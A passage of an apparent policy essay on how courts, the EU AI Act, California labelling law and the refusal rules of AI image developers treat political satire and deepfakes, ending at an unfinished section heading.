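Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake in which a candidate promises open borders might please her supporters and anger everybody else, so nobody can say in advance whether it will harm her chances. At the hearing, the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether Kohls's own video broke the law, even though Newsom had promised to ban it, so other satirists had little hope of knowing whether their videos were legal.

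The judge suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. It could also fund public education about AI, or rely on fact-checking tools such as Grok and X's Community Notes, which the satirists' expert had said work at scale.

The weakest part of the ruling is its confidence in fact-checking. A note under a post on X doesn't reach someone who gets the same video in a private chat. Grok also generated prompts for fake election pictures when the Brennan Center asked for them. But under strict scrutiny the state has the burden of proof, and Mendez found that California hadn't seriously explored the alternatives.

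Mendez's reading of the law's scope is also open to question. The law covered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, but he held that content need only appear authentic "in some respect". On that reading, almost any good voice impression would be covered. California had made his reading easier, however, by arguing in 2024 that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real.

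The 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta* stretched *Sullivan* by citing it as protection for deliberate lies about the government. The Constitution does protect attacks on the government as an institution, but the actual malice rule lets a named official sue over a deliberate lie about their conduct. The distinction matters because AB 2839 dealt largely with fakes of named people.

### The label that covered the picture

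The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Mendez held that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke". California asked him to strike only the rule about the label's text size and keep the rest of the exemption. He refused because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive.

He was right about this label, which would have hidden the video it was supposed to describe. The broader claim that a compulsory label ruins satire is less convincing, because labels don't seem to have spoiled the joke in Kohls's video. It was still on YouTube during the later appeal, marked as a parody and carrying the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

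Mendez wrote in 2024 that a narrow enough labelling rule might be constitutional. That leaves some room for laws that don't single out satire, such as California's AI Transparency Act. His objection also doesn't apply to a developer that chooses to put a small mark on its own pictures, because nobody is compelling it to.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

Newsom's other bill, AB 2655, applied to large platforms instead of the people who post. It required the platforms to give users a way to report deceptive election fakes, and to remove some of the fakes and label others. X and the video site Rumble challenged the law, and Mendez ruled for them at a hearing on 5 August 2025.

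Mendez relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. He didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, so Congress could bring that question back by amending Section 230.

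California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that promise ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

### The appeal, and the cases in Minnesota and Hawaii

California appealed on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed in March, lists only issues concerning AB 2655. The Ninth Circuit, which is hearing the appeal, had no reported decision by early December 2026.

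The ruling against AB 2839 therefore stands, but the final order only stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the law against Kohls, the Bee and Rickert. Other satirists could cite Mendez's reasoning, but the order doesn't cover them. It also isn't directed at the private viewers and candidates whom the law allows to sue.

Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where he and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged a ban on election deepfakes in September 2024. In January 2025 the federal district court refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. It reasoned that the ban covered only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so Kohls's labelled parodies were not at risk, and that Franson had waited too long to seek urgent relief. The decision left open whether the ban is constitutional. It also shows that a reasonable-viewer test can protect satirists,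 even though the court relied on that test to deny Kohls's request.

The Babylon Bee sued over Hawaii's law, and the federal court there ruled on 30 January 2026. Alliance Defending Freedom cites that ruling alongside *Kohls* to argue that states have less restrictive alternatives, which suggests the Bee won on similar grounds.

Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are still no federal rules on AI in elections and that the states haven't converged on an approach.

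### A company's freedom to refuse

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a satirist has no First Amendment claim against OpenAI, Google or Midjourney for refusing to make a picture.

A developer probably has its own constitutional right to refuse requests for satirical images. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feed as the platform's own expression. Alliance Defending Freedom uses that case to defend Rumble's control over what it hosts. The same argument would protect a developer whose image generator refused to illustrate one of the Bee's articles.

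The law is different when an official forces a developer to refuse. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. A governor who threatened to investigate a developer unless it blocked parodies of him would violate this rule.

Daniel Lyons, who welcomed the decision on AB 2839, argued in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (2025) that private solutions are constitutionally sounder than letting the state police the truth. He is right about the law, but if the main generators all refuse a joke, most people can't make it, and nobody has to defend the refusal in court as California had to defend AB 2839. Developers should take some of Mendez's objections seriously, though the law doesn't require it. Midjourney's rule against "inflammatory" pictures of public figures has much the same faults as AB 2839,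 because it is vague and mainly restricts critics.

In other respects a company can reasonably be stricter than the law. The First Amendment protected Hustler's parody of Falwell, but a generator should still refuse to illustrate it, because the result would be a sexual picture of a real man made without his consent. A wrong refusal also does less damage than a wrong court judgment, because the user loses a picture and can often get another version elsewhere.

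### Can the developer be sued for the picture?

Someone who posts a fake photograph of a senator in handcuffs and presents it as news may have to pay the senator damages. The law is unsettled on whether the company behind the generator could also be liable. Shapanka warns that developers face "outdated rules written for other problems".

Section 230, which protected platforms from AB 2655, may not protect the developer of an image generator. It covers information provided by someone else, and it treats anyone who helps create the information as a provider. A user who types "senator in handcuffs" supplies the idea, but the generator adds the face, the police officer and the lighting. The developer's claim to immunity looks weakest for details that nobody requested, such as the real news anchor whom Google's generator added to a fake broadcast.

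Defamation law is a poor fit as well. The developer shows the picture to the user, who usually knows that it is invented because he asked for it. An official's reputation suffers only when the user shows it to others as real. The official would also have to prove actual malice, and software doesn't know or doubt anything. *Sullivan* required the people responsible for the publication to have the knowledge themselves, and no employee sees most generated pictures. That defence could weaken once somebody has warned the company about a particular fake and its generator keeps making it. Private people generally don't have to prove actual malice, so they would have an easier case.

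In the best-known case so far, which was about text, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and hadn't believed the claim. Someone who comes across a generated photograph on X has seen no such warnings, so the court's reasoning may not apply.

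The *right of publicity*, which lets people control certain uses of their name and likeness, varies from state to state. It mostly concerns commercial use, such as putting a singer's face on a T-shirt. California's statute makes exceptions for news, public affairs and political campaigns. It isn't clear whether a company that sells subscriptions to a generator makes commercial use of every face its users request. California's courts give more protection to works that transform a likeness than to literal copies, so a caricature is probably safer than a photorealistic portrait.

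A Tennessee law covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation, but a general image generator has many other uses.

This uncertainty gives developers a reason to refuse too much. They could face an expensive lawsuit over a picture of a fabricated arrest, but users can't sue them for refusing to depict the president as pope.

### The reasonable viewer as a refusal rule

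The reasonable-viewer test appeals to developers because it permits absurd pictures without requiring anyone to judge whether they are funny, fair or respectful. But courts apply it to a finished publication, so they can consider that an article appeared on a satirical site or that a video had "parody" in its title. A generator's developer has to decide without that context, and Musk's post shows how easily it gets lost later. The developer would therefore have to ask what a reasonable person would think if they saw only the picture.

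That version of the test gives different results from the law.

| Photorealistic picture | Could the subject win a defamation case? | Would AB 2839 have covered it before an election? | Would a reasonable person who saw only the picture take it as real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president in papal robes | No | No | No |
| A senator, running for re-election, in handcuffs | Yes, if the poster knowingly presented it as real | Yes, unless it was labelled satire | Yes |
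| Two rival candidates shaking hands | Probably not | Unclear, because it might help or hurt them | Yes |
| A leader carrying a child out of a flood | No, because it flatters him | No, on Mendez's reading | Yes |

As the handshake shows, the test used by itself would rule out any photorealistic picture of an official doing something ordinary, and some satire needs such pictures. One of the Bee's articles was headlined "Gavin Newsom Demands Answers from Whoever's in Charge of California". A picture of the governor at a lectern would suit it because the whole joke is in the headline.

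A developer could narrow the rule by also asking whether the false belief would matter. The developer could judge this from what the picture shows, such as a named person committing a crime or rescuing a child. AB 2839's wording is a poor model because harm to somebody's "electoral prospects" depends on how voters react, which nobody can know when the request comes in. Defamation law doesn't cover the false rescue, since it hurts nobody's reputation, so a developer who wants to cover false praise has to go beyond that law.

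The test also depends on a hypothetical viewer who is more careful than many real ones. The satirists' own lawyers say that Trump once mistook a Bee article for real news and reposted it, and that USA Today consulted 15 sources before concluding that another was satire. Courts accept such confusion because otherwise what people may publish would depend on the most gullible readers.

Developers should mostly accept these mistakes too, but there can be many of them. If one in a hundred views of Musk's post involved a mistake, that would be about a million mistakes. For borderline pictures, a small visible mark inside the image would prevent some of them without the generator refusing the request, and unlike California's notice, it wouldn't have to cover the joke.

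## Labelling duties and the exception for satire in the European Union and California

Judge Mendez thought a compulsory label would ruin a satirist's joke. The European Union still requires a label on satire that looks real, but lets the satirist choose a form that doesn't spoil the work. California relies on hidden marks, which people can read only with special software. Both sets of rules took effect in early August 2026. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that Josh Becker, a California state senator, had worked on the rules with EU lawmakers.

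### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives developers and professional users separate duties. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires developers to mark everything their generators make "in a machine-readable format", so that software can detect it as AI-made. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must tell viewers that it is artificial. If the fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the user must still disclose it, but only in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work.

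All of these duties now apply. They began on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The law firm Ropes & Gray says this was the only extension to Article 50, so professional users have had to disclose deep fakes since August. Pictures already circulating before 2 August don't need marks, as Cobalt, another law firm, explains. A company that violates Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

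The marking duty has no exception for satire and hardly needs one, since a hidden mark doesn't change how a picture looks. It does exempt ordinary editing, which under guidelines the European Commission (2026) adopted on 20 July includes cropping, small colour corrections and the removal of red-eye. A generator must mark a picture if it substantially changes a face, alters somebody's skin colour or shifts the colours so far that the picture's message changes. Adding tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest photograph would therefore require a mark. Using a generator to make the water in Donald Trump's Reflecting Pool look bluer than in Barack Obama's would also require one, because the difference in colour was the picture's whole message.

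In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice on how developers can comply. Developers who sign it put signed metadata and an invisible watermark into each picture, and give the public a free tool that checks for them. Offering users a button that adds a visible label is optional. OpenAI's combination of C2PA metadata and SynthID already follows this pattern.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. Article 50 applies to a complete open-source generator, but the Commission's guidelines exclude a free model released without the software around it.

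### Which pictures need a visible label

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that looks like real people, things, places or events and that somebody could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The maker's intention doesn't matter, so a joke can be a deep fake if it looks real enough. The Commission excludes scenes that break the laws of nature and couldn't mislead anyone, such as a person flying unaided or an elephant driving a car.

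American courts ask what a reasonable person would believe. The European Commission instead tells professional users to consider everyone who is likely to see the picture, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. If the picture would fool those groups, it may count as a deep fake. This is a reasonable test for requiring a label, which is little trouble for an honest poster and helps the people who would otherwise be fooled. It would be a bad test for banning pictures, because almost any photorealistic joke might fool somebody.

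Suppose a campaign or newspaper posts one of these AI-made pictures in the EU. The generator has to put a hidden mark in all five, but the rules on visible labels differ.

| Picture | Visible label? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A minister drawn as a donkey | No | Nobody could think it shows a real event |
| A president flying like Superman, photorealistic | No | People can't fly unaided |
| A president in papal robes, photorealistic | Probably a discreet one | A few viewers might believe it, but most will see a joke or a fantasy |
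| A senator in handcuffs, photorealistic | Yes, a full one | It is believable, and nothing in it suggests satire |
| A leader carrying a child out of a flood, photorealistic | Yes, a full one | It is believable, and flattery has no exemption |

For a full label, the code calls for an icon with the letters "AI", placed inside the picture where people will notice it without clicking. Videos should show it at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. The generator's hidden mark doesn't count as a label, because viewers can't see it.

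The last row shows an advantage of Article 50 over AB 2839, the California law that Mendez struck down. As Mendez read it, AB 2839 ignored fakes that helped a candidate. Article 50 applies whether a fake flatters or attacks, so a campaign has to label a fake picture of a rescue just as it would one of an arrest.

### Satire that is "evidently" satire

The Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. Its example is an altered picture placing a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. By that definition, an admirer's picture of the president as pope isn't satire. It could still qualify for the lighter duty as a creative work, which only has to involve creative choices. Regulators therefore don't need to decide whether the person who posted it was mocking the president or honouring him. Such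 intent can be hard to judge, and Stephen Colbert's viewers couldn't agree on whether he was sincere.

The word "evidently" is much more restrictive. If viewers might be unsure what kind of picture it is, the full label applies, and a picture that both informs and entertains counts as informative. This makes it harder for deadpan satire to qualify for the exception. A realistic picture of Gavin Newsom at a lectern, with the joke only in the headline, looks like a news photograph. But the Commission lets publishers take the setting into account, so The Babylon Bee would probably qualify on its own site. Its case would be weaker on X, where the same picture would appear between real news posts.

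Neither the Act nor the code explains exactly what a satirist has to do. The code exempts satirical works from its usual rules on where to put the icon. Signatories promise instead to disclose such fakes in a way that preserves the work's quality and normal use, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which adds almost nothing to what the Act requires. A small mark in the corner would presumably be enough, but it has to be there when people first see the work. Kat Wall's advert in Texas, which was labelled a parody only at the end, would have broken this rule in the EU even if it was evidently satire.

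Most people who make political jokes don't have to label anything, because the disclosure duty covers only professional use. The Commission's examples of exempt people include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The law firm William Fry reads the exemption more narrowly and warns that a deepfake criticising a local politician may only appear to qualify. Anyone who regularly earns money from posting counts as a professional. Platforms and people who only pass on someone else's fake have no duty under Article 50.

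The exemption lets a citizen post a single joke about the mayor without having to learn EU law. It also covers a citizen who posts a believable picture of the mayor being arrested, although other laws, such as defamation law, may still apply.

The duty applies to professional users outside Europe. The Commission counts public authorities as possible users, along with people abroad who post deep fakes on the open internet. A White House picture like the one of Levy Armstrong would seem to need a label if staff made it with AI today, though a European regulator seems unlikely to be able to collect the fine.

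### Caricature in Strasbourg and Denmark

Europeans had legal protection for caricature long before the AI Act. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, but unlike the First Amendment it expressly lets states restrict speech to protect people's reputations. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a restriction goes too far.

In 1998 an artists' association in Vienna exhibited a painting by Otto Mühl that showed well-known people in sexual acts, with painted bodies and faces taken from newspaper photographs. One was Walter Meischberger, a former politician of the right-wing Freedom Party. Austrian courts banned the association from showing the painting and awarded him damages. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria by four votes to three. The majority held that satire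 exaggerates and distorts reality to provoke, so judges must examine any restriction on it with particular care. The dissenting judges gave more weight to Meischberger's dignity and reputation.

The same court protected cruder material in *Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (2022). A local politician had put cartoons on his blog that showed the mayor as a donkey and a female councillor as a half-naked sow. Portuguese courts convicted him of defaming the councillor, but the Strasbourg court found that they had not paid enough attention to the political dispute the cartoons were part of.

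These judgments strongly support a developer that draws ministers as donkeys. They also protect some sexual caricature, which the main AI companies refuse to make. The companies can keep that rule, because the court limits what governments may punish but doesn't oblige anyone to make a picture. A generator can also produce a convincing naked body, whereas nobody could mistake Mühl's painted figures for a photograph.

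Denmark's government has taken a different approach. Its 2025 bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's face, body or voice without their permission. It would exempt caricature, satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm others.

As drafted, the exemption treats praise more strictly than mockery. A satirist could share a realistic picture of the prime minister as a clown without asking her, but an admirer would need her permission to share one of her as a war hero. Midjourney's rules, by contrast, are stricter on mockery. The need for permission wouldn't do much to limit official flattery, however, because a leader will readily consent to her own party's heroic pictures.

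### California's hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act puts its main duties on developers. Their generators must embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio as far as technically feasible. The data includes the company's name, the generator and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers must also provide a free tool that lets anyone upload a file or enter a link to check whether that company's generator made or altered it.

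California rewrote the law on 30 September 2026, less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The law used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any that the public in California can use. The hidden data must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must show whether AI created the content or only altered it. The checking tool can ignore minor changes such as cropping.

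California also dropped the requirement that developers offer users a visible label. Users never had to apply the label, but developers can now comply without giving them any way to mark a joke visibly.

The Act needs no exception for satire because it doesn't require satirists to add anything viewers can see. As a result, a picture can comply fully and still look like an ordinary photograph. Platforms could solve this by reading the hidden data and displaying a label. A 2025 amendment gives large platforms duties of this kind, which, as passed, begin in 2027.

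### The fake pictures of Donald Trump and Natalie Harp

In mid-September 2026, AI-made pictures spread online that purported to show Donald Trump kissing his aide Natalie Harp on a golf course. *REVEALED*, a Washington Post story (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026), reports that one post on X drew more than 10 million views. The White House called the picture "clearly a fake photo" and blamed Democrats.

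A clear version and a blurry version of the picture appeared on the same Monday. Commenters soon pointed out that the woman's hand had six fingers in the clear one, and OpenAI's detector found that the company's tools had been used. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a fact-checker at the BBC, got no result for the blurry version from OpenAI's or Google's detector, but he later found another copy that Google's tool flagged. Hany Farid, an expert on AI images at Dartmouth College, thought somebody had probably blurred the clear picture, perhaps to remove the watermark. Blurring also makes an extra finger easier to miss. By the time Sardarizadeh published his findings that Thursday, millions of people had seen the picture.

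Mykhailo Rohoza, whose post drew the 10 million views, said he had shared the picture as a joke, and that he had found the blurry version online and used ChatGPT to brighten and enhance it. If so, ChatGPT could have added OpenAI's watermark to his copy even if the original was a genuine photograph. The watermark was therefore good evidence that somebody had used ChatGPT, but it couldn't prove on its own that the kiss was invented.

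The same problem soon arose with a real photograph. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, the congressman Ro Khanna posted a picture that many people called fake because it carried a SynthID watermark. He explained that he had used AI to hide some family photographs in the background, but many people still didn't believe him, Novak (2026) reports in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*

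By 1 December, more fake pictures of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course were circulating. ZeroGPT, a detector that appears near the top of Google's search results, rated one of them "93% real", and a second public detector also classified it as real. A check for SynthID found OpenAI's watermark in both a sharp copy and a pixelated one. Novak also had reason to think the scene was invented because the woman didn't look like Harp and no reliable source had reported such a scene.

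Detectors that don't rely on a watermark look for other traces of AI in the picture. The EU code treats this method as too immature to meet the Act's standards and makes it optional. A wrong result from such a detector can do more harm than no result, because people use it to argue that a fake is genuine.

The pictures carried the kind of hidden mark that both laws require, but Article 50 would probably not have required the people best known for posting them to add a label. Rohoza seems to have posted as a private person. Keith Edwards, a left-wing influencer who used the clear picture to advertise a YouTube video, is a professional, but he said his team had found it online. Only the unknown person who made it might have had to label it, and only if they were acting professionally.

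A hidden mark can show a fact-checker within seconds which company's tool to ask about, and the fact-checker can then look for the original. Finding the mark still takes some expertise. Google's chatbot Gemini recognises only the marks of Google's own tools, according to the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026), so somebody checking a ChatGPT picture has to know to use OpenAI's detector. That detector can't check videos, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. The EU code describes a possible remedy, a "signpost" mark that directs software to the right company's detector.

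The hidden mark does not help a person scrolling past until a platform turns it into a label or a fact-checker publishes the result of checking for it.

### Asking a chatbot, and reading a notice

Somebody who doubts a picture may ask a chatbot about it. The Brennan Center showed chatbots the fake election pictures it had made with AI tools earlier in 2026, and most failed to recognise them, even those they had made themselves. The researchers tried again after California's law took effect. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the law requires AI images to carry digital labels but "most chatbots aren't looking for them".

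Videos gave similar results before the law. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that when NewsGuard removed the visible watermark from Sora videos, Grok failed to identify them as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. ChatGPT failed this often even though its developer, OpenAI, also makes Sora.

A company can apparently obey California's law while its chatbot gives wrong answers, because the law requires a checking tool but doesn't require the chatbot to use it. This looks easy to fix, since a chatbot that receives a picture could first run the company's own detector and report the result. If the detector finds nothing, the chatbot should say that it can't tell, because a blurred copy or a picture from another company's generator may carry no mark the detector can read.

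Viewers don't always use accurate labels as the designers hope. In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), 15 viewers each assessed nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The notices on the posts varied, and some explained how and why the creator had used AI and which parts of the image it had changed. Viewers used these details, and some became more aware that a picture can be partly AI-made. But approving of a creator's openness didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, because an honest creator can still illustrate a false claim. The study was small, and its viewers were examining posts for researchers, so they probably read the notices far more carefully than they would in an ordinary feed.

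Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled pictures. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. They also made people more inclined to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. The participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim. The EU code states explicitly that its label indicates a picture's origin, not its trustworthiness, but viewers can't learn this from an icon that shows only the letters "AI".

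This side effect matters more when platforms label only some fakes. In an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that LeeYouk cites, only 61% of test uploads with standard AI marks received a label. If viewers learn to expect a label on every fake, the other 39% may look more genuine than they would without any labelling.

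## Six possible rules applied to the same requests

Labels and watermarks can help only once a picture exists. Before that, the developer has to decide whether to make it, and could use any of six rules to do so. It could refuse to depict any named official, or depict officials unless they opt out. It could refuse scenes that might pass for a record of a real event, or make those scenes only as drawings. It could make everything lawful but mark it, or refuse only fixed categories such as sexual images and interference with voting.

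Suppose users send the same seven requests to six generators, each of which follows a different one of these rules. Every request except the one for the donkey is for a photorealistic picture, and none includes a caption. The press photograph, like the one of Nekima Levy Armstrong, shows a woman under arrest who holds no office.

| Request | Refuse named officials | Allow an opt-out | Refuse believable scenes | Draw believable scenes | Mark everything lawful | Refuse fixed categories |
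|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president as pope | Refuse | Make, unless he opts out | Make | Make | Make and mark | Make |
| A leader as war hero, for his own account | Refuse | Make, unless he opts out | Probably refuse | Probably draw | Make and mark | Make |
| A senator dancing with a rival | Refuse | Make, unless either opts out | Refuse | Draw | Make and mark | Make |
| A mayor in handcuffs | Refuse | Make, unless she opts out | Refuse | Draw | Make and mark | Make |
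| A minister drawn as a donkey | Refuse | Make, unless he opts out | Make | Make | Make and mark | Make |
| Tears added to a real press photograph | Make | Make, unless she opts out | Refuse | Draw | Make and mark | Make |
| An official kissing an aide | Refuse | Make, unless either opts out | Refuse | Draw | Make and mark | Unclear |

Only the rules that depend on who is in the picture can block the pope and donkey pictures. Refusing every named official would still allow the picture of the woman in tears, because she isn't an official, even though this sounds like the strictest rule. The war hero picture is hard to classify because viewers may doubt the muscles but still believe that the leader fought.

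### Refusing every named official

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, came close to this rule in its *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024), which asked developers to prohibit realistic images, video and audio of political figures. The donkey picture would be allowed because it isn't realistic. The group also wanted the ban to include political and electoral events, which would have covered the fake ballots that ChatGPT was making while it blocked pictures of candidates.

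The rule's main advantage is that a company can adopt it quickly. The group published its advice in July 2024, less than four months before the American election, and software can recognise the name "Joe Biden" without having to detect whether a request is a joke. The danger also seemed to be growing fast. X users write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and CCDH had reported that the number of notes mentioning AI rose by an average of 130% a month between January 2023 and January 2024. Growth that fast is possible only from a very small starting number, but in early 2024 nobody could know how high the number would go.

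The harm to satire is severe. When Greene and colleagues compared their original requests with OpenAI's rewritten versions, the average similarity in meaning never fell below 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet a request for a thoughtful Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, became one for a thoughtful "male public figure". OpenAI had changed very little by that measure, but it had removed the official's identity, which a satirist needs.

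Blocking by name also tends to protect the most famous people best. After a sudden change in late October 2024, Stability AI blocked 96% of requests about the four people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of requests about the other four politicians, one of whom was the sitting president. A small-town mayor would probably have got no protection, though a fake picture of her arrest could hurt her more than a similar picture would hurt Donald Trump.

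### Does an opt-out let officials veto mockery?

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025), Joanne Jang of OpenAI describes the goal of the company's looser rules as "to embrace humility" about how much it doesn't know. An opt-out suits that goal because the developer doesn't have to predict which pictures will hurt somebody; the person who would be hurt can decide. This is a good argument for private people, as long as they hear about the list in time, which for Levy Armstrong would have meant opting out before her arrest.

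An official's veto can also block jokes about other people. Ken Paxton's advert mocked John Cornyn, a fellow Republican, by showing him dancing with Jasmine Crockett. If Crockett had opted out, a generator with this rule would have refused to generate the dance, which would have shielded Cornyn from the joke. An opt-out can also favor one candidate in an election. If only one candidate has opted out, that candidate's supporters can still use the generator to mock the opponent, but the opponent's supporters can't use it to respond in kind.

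A worldwide opt-out list would also let a ruler silence foreigners. Some evidence already suggests that AI systems carry repressive norms across borders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. This pattern appeared outside the countries that enforce such restrictions, and the Board couldn't establish the cause. The study covered text, so it doesn't show how image generators behave. But with an opt-out, a ruler who jails cartoonists at home could get the same result by filling in a form to stop ChatGPT from drawing him for a user in Toronto.

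Laws can give officials a similar veto. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says bills letting people sue over the use of their identity "are having a moment". Courts can at least apply the exceptions in such laws, such as California's for news and public affairs, whereas an official who opts out of a generator doesn't have to give a reason.

The veto may have had little practical effect so far. About two weeks after OpenAI announced the opt-out, the Australian university UTS (2025) remarked that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against it or not to know about it. The opt-out doesn't protect politicians who don't know about it from fake pictures of their arrest, and those who learn of it because a joke has annoyed them will use it against jokes.

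A developer could fix much of this by limiting what officials can block. A minister could block believable scenes, such as the kiss, but not the donkey. The developer could also publicly tell voters which officials have opted out. Private people could keep the full opt-out without having their names published.

### Refusing believable scenes, or drawing them instead

These two rules sort the seven requests in the same way and differ only in what the user gets. Their strength is that they depend only on the picture itself, not on whether the subject is important or the joke is polite. They allow the pope and the donkey and catch the handcuffs, the kiss and the tears. Unfortunately, they would also catch the dance, even though a photorealistic version of Paxton's joke would do little harm to anyone who believed it.

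Google's Gemini refused when Pearl, testing it for Gizmodo, asked for a "CCTV-style screenshot" of somebody emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota. It replied that it couldn't make "unsafe images", and would presumably have told a satirist the same. That was one attempt, and the Brennan Center's researchers found that month that Gemini had made convincing election fakes easier to produce. But the wording of his request may give developers a useful clue, because the look of security footage is more useful to a forger than to most satirists.

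Ahmed, one of the Brennan Center's researchers, suggests that "in certain cases, the best answer is an outright refusal," because several generators quietly left out the incriminating part of a scene, which another generator could then put back. He also praises OpenAI's switch to cartoons as proof that modest changes can solve much of the problem.

The two positions are compatible, because a drawing suits some scenes better than others. A cartoon of a mayor in handcuffs can express the opinion that she belongs in prison without looking like evidence that police have arrested her. Drawing a forged government memo as a cartoon helps very little, because people can still read the false figures. OpenAI seems unsure what to do with memos. When the Brennan Center asked ChatGPT for one in October, the faster mode drew a cartoon and the slower mode refused.

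Making the image a drawing works worst for the request to add tears. Levy Armstrong's arrest was real, so a cartoon of her weeping would still mislead viewers about how she behaved, and they would have no reason to think the artist had invented the tears. Refusing that edit would limit her critics very little, since they can use the unaltered photograph.

Both rules also depend on how widely the developer applies them. The rule OpenAI adopted covers only scenes connected with voting, and ChatGPT still made most of the false pictures of candidates that NewsGuard requested. A generator that turned every believable scene into a cartoon would have done so with most of those pictures, but also with many innocent scenes, such as two rivals shaking hands.

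### Making everything lawful and marking it

Free-speech groups make the best case for allowing every lawful image. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ask whether the AI industry accepts international standards on free speech. They worry that a few companies' terms of service could come to matter more than the law. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) cites its earlier finding that companies' broad and vague rules often led to "undue restrictions on speech and access to information". By April 2025 some models had become more open.

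This research is mostly about chatbots, but its complaint about broad, vague rules also fits image generators, such as Midjourney's ban on "inflammatory" pictures of public figures. A generator that refuses only illegal pictures leaves the public to argue about taste, and an official can't change what it allows by complaining.

Supporters of this rule can also argue that the danger has been smaller than people feared. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people worried about fake content made with AI. It argues that such fears distract from structural threats to democracy. The low view counts in the Canadian election study also support this argument. But they are better evidence against panic than against precautions, because a fake picture of a mayor's arrest can still harm her if it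 spreads in her town, even if the national average is low.

It is harder to defend marking fabricated pictures on free-speech grounds than to defend making them. Writing about text watermarks in Techdirt in August 2026, Mike Masnick argued that the EU wrote its AI Act to counter a danger that has hardly appeared, and that honest users will bear most of the burden. A hidden mark in a picture is usually less of a burden, but Ro Khanna suffered from one when people called his real photograph fake.

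The rule's main weakness is that it relies entirely on the marks. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a checker that opened to the public in October. It can detect pictures made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a Korean company, but not those made with other companies' tools. Novak also asked Gemini about an AI picture of Trump and Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's character. Gemini correctly said that Grimace was fake, but it called the photograph of the two men real. An absurd detail may not give a picture away, because a viewer could make the same mistake and conclude that somebody had added a joke to a real photograph.

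Visible marks can disappear too, as when ChatGPT's faster mode removed one from a forged government memo. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that he would like a common standard for hidden marks, or at least tools that can read every company's. Either would help fact-checkers a great deal, but even a perfect mark wouldn't fully protect the mayor. In the Bristol experiments, about half of viewers relied on a faked confession even though they had read that it was fake.

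### Refusing only fixed categories

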